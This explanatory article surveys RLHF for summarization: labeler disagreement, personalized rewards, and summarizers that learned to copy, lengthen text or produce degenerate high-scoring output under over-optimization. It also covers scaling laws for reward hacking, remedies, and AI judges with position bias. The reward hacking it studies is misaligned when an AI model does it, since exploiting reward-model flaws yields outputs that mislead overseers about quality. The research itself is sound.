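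The reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes. If all four people independently matched one shared view 80% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Jha expects such reversals to harm reward models because the models train on individual labels, but didn't test this. Training on thousands of pairs averages out some of the noise in those labels.

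*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* provides better evidence of lasting differences between individuals. It compared one pooled reward model with models that had a separate final layer for each of the five busiest labelers, or each of two clusters of labelers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both alternatives predicted the labelers' choices significantly better than the pooled model.

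So even labelers whom the researchers had trained to one standard weren't interchangeable. But these labelers mostly judged different pairs, perhaps at different stages of the project, and a personal layer could reflect those differences as well as differences in taste.

A separate model for every person would need a lot of data from each. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce this by learning a few shared reward functions and giving each person a set of weights that add up to 1:

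reward for a person = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + … + w_B · r_B

Suppose r₁ mostly rewards coverage and scores wedding summary A 1.5 higher than B, while r₂ mostly rewards brevity and scores B 1 higher than A. For someone who weights them 0.8 and 0.2, the combined score favours A by 1.0, and they choose A 73% of the time. For someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it favours B by 0.25, and they choose A 44% of the time. A pooled model would predict about a 58% chance of choosing A for both people. For a new person, the method keeps the shared functions and learns only the weights, from just a few comparisons. Bose and colleagues report that it predicted new people's preferences better than earlier methods on several datasets.

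Personal rewards help most when each reader can have their own summary. If everyone gets the same one, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences. Suppose three people score summary A at 2, 2 and −1, and all score summary B at 0.5. A has the higher average, but B is better for the least satisfied person. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent social groups. It also warns that methods designed for diversity can still lose it if they in the end select one acceptable answer as the target.

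Protecting the least satisfied person requires everyone's scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. It can also reward exaggeration. In an example from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, one labeler gives the first of two answers a 60% chance of being better, and everyone else gives it 20%. Under a rule that takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%, the group's probability for the first answer is 33%. If the lone labeler claims 87% instead, it rises to 60%, which matches that labeler's real opinion.

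## What do the choices reward besides good summaries?

Labelers' choices can also reward copied sentences, extra length and a confident tone. In the 2019 study, labelers preferred copied sentences so consistently that the summarizer learned to do little but copy. The 2020 study avoided that, but its reward model gave higher scores to long summaries, and policies trained too hard against it wrote nonsense that scored well. Newer comparisons can correct a reward model that mispredicts what labelers want, but they don't help when the labelers themselves overlook something, such as a false statement in a fluent summary.

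### The summarizer that copied

In the 2019 study, labelers preferred summaries from a model trained on 60,000 labels to the reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worrying. OpenAI later said that labelers often gave high marks to summaries the researchers considered average. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

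Labelers preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles, and to the reference summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

The model did vary what it copied. Its summaries began with the same three words as the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". But GPT-2 already skipped greetings before any training on comparisons, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned which sentences matter.

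The researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind and counted those in which the source supported every statement.

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on 60,000 comparisons | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries, then on comparisons | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

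The last model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It paraphrased instead, often inaccurately, swapping names or merging sentences into false statements. Labelers preferred the copying model's summary to this model's for 80% of posts and 74% of articles.

### Why labelers preferred copies

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to write an accurate summary. The labelers' instructions warned against unsupported statements but not against copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before any training on the labelers' choices, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers picked them and training made copying more common. If so, the labelers did what the researchers had asked.

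Ziegler and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Their second explanation is that some labelers used copying as a shortcut when judging summaries. Spotting a copied sentence is quick, while checking a paraphrase requires reading the source carefully.

Length may also have affected the choices. The researchers showed labelers model summaries of 55 to 75 tokens, and Reddit users often write shorter ones. The 2019 study didn't adjust for length, so some of the 96% may come from summaries that had room for more information.

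The figure is also weak evidence of quality because the labelers who tested the model came from the same pool as those who trained it. If they shared a shortcut for judging summaries, the model would learn to exploit it and then do well in the test by exploiting it again. The researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous".

The 2020 study suggests that the labelers' habits mattered. The labelers gave low marks to sentences copied from the start of Reddit posts. For the post by the woman with two jobs, the first two sentences got 7 for accuracy but 3 overall, because they describe her jobs and leave out her mistake.

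The 2020 policies also copied less. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. This share was 46% for the larger policy, 49% for the supervised baseline and 61% for a model of the same size with no summarization training. But these policies started from the supervised baseline, and the 2019 model that started that way hardly copied on Reddit either. The starting point could therefore explain much of the drop in copying, though not the low marks for copied openings.

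### Tests with altered summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested what their reward model had learned by giving it pairs in which one summary was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often the reward model scored that summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same, with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
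| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | The title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | The same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |

The reward model is very good at detecting who did what to whom, but it is less sensitive to sentence order. The larger version preferred the title written twice more than 40% of the time.

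The test with the added question used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't looking for advice. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary. The smaller model seems to have learned to reward such a request regardless of the post, since it scored the version with the pointless question higher about two thirds of the time. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but did worse on the doubled title, so a larger reward model doesn't fix every flaw.

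Labelers' small improvements to summaries give a more realistic test. In one summary, a labeler corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", which raised the score by 0.64. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means the reward model predicted that about 65% of people would prefer the correction. Another summary was about a writer whose friend had smashed her phone over a picture of a tarantula. The labeler changed the ending to say that the writer had lost a good phone instead of a good friend, and the score fell by 0.64.

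### The preference for length

Some of the labelers' improvements shortened a summary and others lengthened it. The main text and the appendix of the 2020 study give slightly different results for these edits. The figures here are from the appendix and cover both kinds of edit.

| Effect of the edit | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% |
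| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% |

When an edit made a summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version as often as people did. When an edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it about 10 percentage points less often than people did (the main text gives 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people). People also liked the longer edits more, perhaps because adding a missing fact is usually a bigger improvement than cutting a few words, but the reward model favored them more strongly than people did.

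The reward model exaggerates labelers' preference for longer summaries less on ordinary comparisons. On pairs from the larger supervised baseline, it favoured the longer summary 60% of the time, compared with 57% for labelers.

If the reward model usually scores longer summaries slightly higher, reinforcement learning can train the policy to lengthen every summary. OpenAI reports that its policies ended up writing summaries of about the maximum length allowed, 48 tokens. That limit kept the harm small, but without it the same bias could have produced far longer summaries.

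### When training goes too far

Over-optimization means training a policy so hard against a reward model that people like its output less while its score still rises. This happened when Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. They measured how often labelers preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries, and how often the reward model predicted they would.

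When the penalty is strong, labelers mostly like the changes the policy makes. As the penalty weakens, training favours unfamiliar summaries that the reward model scores much too high, so the predicted win rate keeps rising while labelers choose the policy's summaries less often.

According to OpenAI, the best summaries scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Almost no summary written by a person scores far above that, so there is little reason to trust scores that high.

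In one post, an athletic 28-year-old from San Jose asks if it is too late to take up gymnastics. One model's reasonable summary says just that. The most heavily trained policy began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane plea for a change of "policy". It wrote nearly the same thing about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent. In all three summaries, someone is being stubborn, the effects are bad in two respects, and the writer begs for help.

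These summaries still give a rough idea of the post, but they are long and end with a plea, two features that the reward models overrated in the other tests. Training may have reinforced these features because the reward model overrated them, although nobody tested which features produced the high scores.

### Experiments with a simulated judge

Measuring over-optimization with people requires many new judgments for every policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response, they could see when real improvement stopped.

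Its score rose and then fell, following a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α measures how quickly the responses improve at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 60,000, the most the researchers tried, would lower the score to 1.16.

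Random errors alone would not produce such a decline. If the reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average:

gain in quality = gain in score · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.5, a response that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. Higher scores would then overstate quality but would still indicate better responses. The gold score can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance by growing larger on unfamiliar text.

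Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't.

The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Some limit is still necessary. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for cheerfulness without a penalty, it wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

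Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most anyone can learn from them is which of those responses is best. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, this gives:

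largest possible gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

Under this formula, doubling the data from 65,000 comparisons to 130,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 3%. The formula also implies that K should be roughly log M, or about 11 for 65,000 comparisons. The final policies in the 2020 study were fairly close to that, at KL distances of 14 and 18, although reinforcement learning requires a larger KL distance than best-of-N for the same improvement.

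The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, it fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while one in which the gain grows in proportion to M reached only 0.571. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish steeply. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

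*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimization in methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred responses from policies trained with these methods.

In all of these experiments with simulated judges, the judge is correct by definition. They show what happens when a reward model predicts its judge's choices incorrectly, but they can't reveal a failure like the copying seen in 2019, when the judges themselves chose the wrong summaries.

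### Do labelers miss factual errors?

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 of the outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, false statements or misrepresentation of its source text.

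The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. False statements and misrepresentations lowered ratings too, but much less.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either with authority or with caution. The researchers checked 300 outputs for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and misrepresentations, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. In cautious writing, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary outputs, although the researchers had found fewer.

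Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. If that reflects a real preference for confident writing, training on people's judgments would make models sound more confident without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with equal quality ratings. This is weak evidence because the models also differed in many other ways.

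The labelers in the 2020 study probably missed fewer errors than the crowdworkers did, because they had months of practice and Reddit posts are short enough to check. The crowdworkers also gave ratings instead of comparing summaries, and only about a third of their material was summaries. Comparing two summaries might make an error easier to spot when they contradict each other, but both can contain the same error.

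A labeler may notice an error but give it little weight in the overall score. In one post from the 2020 study, an 18-year-old can't tell whether the girl he is seeing wants a relationship, yet his own summary says that their feelings were "obviously mutual". A labeler gave the summary 4 for accuracy, which means it contains a substantial unsupported claim, but 7 for coverage and 6 overall. A news summary that got 4 for both accuracy and coverage got 3 overall. Two examples are weak evidence, but Stiennon and colleagues also found that coverage correlated strongly with overall scores across their models.

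### Remedies

Better instructions and training are the obvious remedy when labelers take shortcuts, but instructions help only with problems that the researchers have foreseen. In 2019 they hadn't foreseen copying. Under the 2020 rating guide, a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, can get at most 5 for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated labelers.

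Researchers could also ask raters about accuracy separately and give it a fixed weight in the reward. Stiennon and colleagues collected separate accuracy ratings but used them only for evaluation. However, other flaws in an output can affect how raters judge its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some outputs that answered a different request. The workers correctly called these outputs irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them.

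Untrained people's judgments of accuracy also vary over time. When Tang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate factual consistency again a week later, the ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale. If a reward for accuracy is too large, the policy may go back to copying sentences from the source, since these are nearly always accurate.

The natural remedy for over-optimization is to collect fresh comparisons of summaries from the current policy. Any labeler shown the gymnastics summary would reject it, and the next reward model would learn to give such text a low score. But fresh comparisons don't change what labelers like. The copying model of 2019 was trained with fresh comparisons throughout, so labelers could keep rewarding copying in each round.

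Researchers can control for length by limiting how long summaries may be, as the 2020 study did, or by subtracting an estimate of the length effect from the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction during training didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse, probably because a policy that can no longer gain by writing more will exploit some other flaw. The correction can still help keep summaries short.

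Other remedies change the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe averaging the scores of several models, so that one model's mistake has less effect on the final score. Suppose three reward models give a strange summary scores of 4, 1 and −1, and each gives an ordinary summary a 2. The first model alone would score the strange summary higher, but the strange summary's average is 1.3, below the ordinary summary's 2. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models have learned from the same labelers, such as a preference for longer summaries.

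Two projects from 2026 try to find and remove such biases. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a few non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress irrelevant signals such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimization than with other strong methods.

*IR³* (2026) divides a learned reward into a sound part and a part that policies exploit. Researchers can then train on the sound part alone, subtract the exploited part as a penalty, or limit how much a policy may gain from it. They can also train on responses that score well without the exploited part.

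The two parts can be hard to separate because the same feature may suit a summary of one post but not another. For example, "What should I do?" belongs in a summary of the beach post, but not in a summary of an embarrassing story whose author wants no advice.

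## Can a model help people compare summaries, or replace them?

Models can help people judge summaries by dividing the work on a long text into short steps or by pointing out flaws, and they can also make the choices themselves. In a 2023 test on Reddit posts, a summarizer trained on a model's choices did about as well as one trained on human choices, at less than a tenth of the cost per comparison. But the order of the summaries can affect a model's choice, especially when the two are similar. A model may also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes in its own writing, so people still need to check some of its choices.

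### Summarizing a book in short steps

A labeler has to read a novel before comparing two summaries of it, and Wu and colleagues found that the reading took over 12 hours on average. Their method summarizes a book in parts, so each step is short enough for a person to judge. The policy, a version of GPT-3, works up through the levels in the table until one summary is left.

| Level | What the model summarizes | Longest summary allowed |
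|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 and above | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

An average book has about 200 passages at level 0 and 20 groups at level 1, and the final summary usually comes at level 3. At each step the model also gets earlier summaries from the same level as context for what has happened so far.

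Labelers write example summaries for some steps and compare pairs of the model's summaries for others. They judge each summary only against the text the model had at that step. At level 1, they read at most about 1,700 tokens of summaries instead of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the novel. The comparisons then train a reward model and a policy, much as in the 2020 study.

The test used 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher than the model's, but human summaries were much better on average.

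Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because errors build up. A fact from the book usually has to be kept through four rounds of summarizing. If each round kept 90% of the important facts, only about 66% would reach the final summary.

Errors can also combine. In the novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, the narrator's only brother gets addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury and dies of an overdose. One of the model's summaries treats him as two people. It has her brother Buzz die of an overdose, and then has someone called Nana get injured, become addicted and die of an overdose too. A labeler who has only the summaries from the level below can't tell that Buzz and Nana are the same person.

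Labelers agreed less when they worked from less coherent summaries, so the comparisons get noisier where errors have already built up. Wu and colleagues suggest letting labelers consult the original text when something is confusing. They also found that training on every level of the book worked no better than training on the opening part alone, and their last model trained on every level got worse for reasons they couldn't explain.

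### Critiques written by a model

A model can also help by showing people possible flaws in a summary while still letting them read the whole text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write such critiques, using examples from labelers. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the text is about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the model criticizes it for not mentioning the game.

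In the main experiment, labelers listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With the critiques, labelers found about 50% more flaws.

The labelers may have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also included summaries in which another labeler had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writer of each misleading summary then checked what the other labelers had found.

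| Misleading summaries | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

So labelers didn't become much less careful, although they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The critiques also made them stricter, apparently because they had been too generous when working alone. The average rating of summaries written by the model fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

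Before having labelers look for flaws, the researchers tried using critiques to help labelers choose between summaries, but the results were weaker. Labelers chose faster, but their accuracy improved significantly only with critiques written by people. The model's critiques improved it slightly, within the margin of error. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling.

The accuracy measure may have been part of the problem. A choice counted as correct if it matched the verdict of five people working without critiques. If all five missed a flaw, a labeler who noticed it with the model's help could be marked wrong.

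Saunders and colleagues also used the model to tell honest summaries from misleading ones, and its direct estimate of whether a summary was flawed worked better than an estimate based on its best critique. A model might therefore choose well between two summaries without being able to give people a good reason for its choice.

### Replacing the labelers on Reddit posts

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a model, Google's PaLM 2, pick the better summary in each pair of Reddit summaries from the 2020 study. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

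The researchers gave the model the post, both summaries, and descriptions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked it to explain which summary was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and asked for the preferred summary. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "1" and "2", which contain more information than the answer alone.

Models often favour a summary because of its position. To measure this, the researchers asked the model about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted how often it picked the same position both times.

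| PaLM 2 version | Agreement with labelers | Picked the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Extra-small | 62.7% | 56% |

When position decided the answer, the large version nearly always picked the first summary, while the other two nearly always picked the second. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the two answers:

P(A) = ½ · [P(A when A is first) + P(A when A is second)]

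If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, the average is 0.75. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is a tie. Averaging removes the advantage a summary gets from its position, but it can't produce a preference where the model has none. The researchers then trained the reward model using these averages as target probabilities.

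The large version's 78% isn't comparable to the 73–77% agreement between people in the 2020 study, because Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the labeler had been highly confident, which are easier. A reward model trained on the large version's choices predicted human choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human choices.

That gap hardly affected the final summaries. People ranked summaries from several policies, and the researchers calculated how often each policy beat the supervised baseline. They also estimated the result for summaries of equal length.

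| What the policy learned from | Beat the baseline | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 73% | 61% |
| Large model's choices | 71% | 59% |
| Extra-small model's choices | 68% | 59% |
| Extra-small model's direct scores | 74% | 65% |

In a direct comparison, people preferred the policies trained on human choices and on the large model's choices equally often. The extra-small model's choices also worked as well as the large model's after adjusting for length, even though the extra-small model agreed with labelers much less. But differences of a few points mean little, because in a separate round of judging, a policy trained on human choices got 67% after the length adjustment instead of 61%.

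Model judgment also partly influenced the human side of the comparison, because the researchers used a language model's verdicts, along with their own inspection, to choose which version of each policy to test. They noticed that the policy trained on human choices sometimes invented plausible details, while the one trained on the model's choices sometimes wrote less fluently. A check of 70 examples showed no significant difference between the two in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

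Combining the human and model choices didn't help. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human choices alone in the same test. Lee and colleagues suggest it might work better to train on a model's choices first and then collect human comparisons of the improved policy's summaries.

### How newer models judge summaries

Early chatbots were poor judges of these summaries. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT picked the same Reddit summary as a labeler only about 62% of the time.

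Leading models from early 2026 give verdicts much closer to people's, at least on average. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used five of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both to write summaries and to judge them. The sources included very long documents, science articles and legal texts in 24 languages. Crowdworkers and models ranked each human summary against the five model summaries, and a model's verdict didn't count when its own summary was involved.

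The human summaries beat each model's summaries 66–90% of the time according to the crowdworkers, and 70–95% of the time according to the models. Both groups also rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to the source, but the models' summaries as more coherent. So good model judges don't automatically favour text written by models. But these averages from rankings of six summaries don't show how often a model and a person would choose the same summary from a pair, which is what matters for training a reward model.

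Small models behave differently. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine of them compare two summaries of equal length, one written by a person and one by a model, and showed each pair in both orders. These models rarely chose the human summary. They chose the model-written one more often when its wording was less like the human summary's.

The researchers interpret this as a bias towards model-written text, but nobody checked which summaries people would have preferred. About half of the articles came from CNN/DM, whose highlights often leave out key points, so some of the choices may have been right.

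The results on position are clearer. The more alike the two summaries were, the more often a judge's choice depended on their order. This is a problem for training, because a policy's summaries tend to become harder to tell apart as it improves. Larger judges mostly favoured the last summary and smaller ones the first, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2. Researchers therefore can't assume which position a new judge will favour, and need to test both orders.

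A model's agreement with people on individual items can also look better than it is. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three students and a model scored how well 240 items covered their source. The model's scores correlated with the students' average at 0.71, close to the correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 between pairs of students. But an average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so a fourth student who agreed with the others as well as they agreed among themselves would have correlated with the average at about 0.83.

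### Two summaries or one at a time?

The case for comparisons is weaker for models than for people, since probability-weighted scores did at least as well as comparisons in Licht and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of score on Reddit summaries and had the extra-small PaLM 2 rate each one from 1 to 10. People preferred the policy trained directly on these scores to the one trained on the same model's comparisons 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Scoring avoids the position problem, which affected more than half of this model's comparisons. However, direct training also skipped the reward model and used scores of new summaries throughout, so the result doesn't show that scoring itself was better.

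Comparisons may also be easier to manipulate. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested what happens when a model adds features that a judge likes but that don't improve the answer. Adding these features reversed about 35% of the preferences from comparisons but only 9% of those from scores. Scores may be more stable partly because they are less sensitive, in which case they would also miss some real improvements.

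Scoring summaries individually also has a practical advantage, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each new summary. A judge that only compares must be given a second summary. Jian and colleagues point out that turning its comparisons into individual rewards introduces errors and can make training less stable.

Scores from different models need a common scale because some models are stricter judges than others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates each judge's strictness separately from the quality of the summaries, using ratings that 17 models and eight people gave to 1,600 news summaries.

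### What developers do now

Lambert describes AI feedback as a way to replace or supplement human preference labels. AI feedback began with pairwise choices, and developers now also use models to reward answers that meet written criteria. Public accounts explain these methods better than they explain who makes most of the comparisons.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is an early documented example of training a reward model on both human and model preferences. People have continued to make comparisons since then, including the 6,400 annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference. But it is hard to tell from public accounts how many of the comparisons behind a leading model in 2026 came from people.

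### Cheaper choices and shared mistakes

Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison costs 6 cents from a model, including a second run with the summaries in swapped order, and 67 cents from a person. At those prices, 65,000 comparisons would cost about $3,900 from a model and $44,000 from people. The human figure doesn't include training the labelers, so the real difference could be larger.

A model doesn't get tired, and with the right settings it usually gives the same answer to the same question. But a small change to the question can change the answer a lot. Gao, Ruan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate news summaries for factual consistency, and its average scores for each summarizer correlated with experts' at 0.83. When they added the definitions and step-by-step instructions written for the human raters to the prompt, the correlation fell to −0.15.

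Consistency is also a drawback when the judge is wrong, because more data won't average out a mistake it always makes. If the judge always prefers a fluent summary with an invented detail, the reward model will learn to accept invented details. Lee and colleagues warn that policies trained this way could amplify the judge's biases.

If similar models write the summaries, choose between them and evaluate the result, a mistake they all miss may go unnoticed. Excluding a model's judgments of its own summaries helps, but models from different companies can still have the same weakness.

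Researchers can check a model's choices against a sample of human choices. Liu, Shi and Sun describe research on combining many biased model labels with a few good human ones. In a simple version, people might judge 500 of the pairs that a model has already judged. If the model picks the longer summary 65% of the time on those pairs and people pick it 57% of the time, researchers can estimate the model's extra preference for length and correct for it.

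This only works for flaws that people notice. For long texts or very polished summaries, it may be better to give people fewer pairs to check, a list of possible flaws, and enough time to read the whole source.
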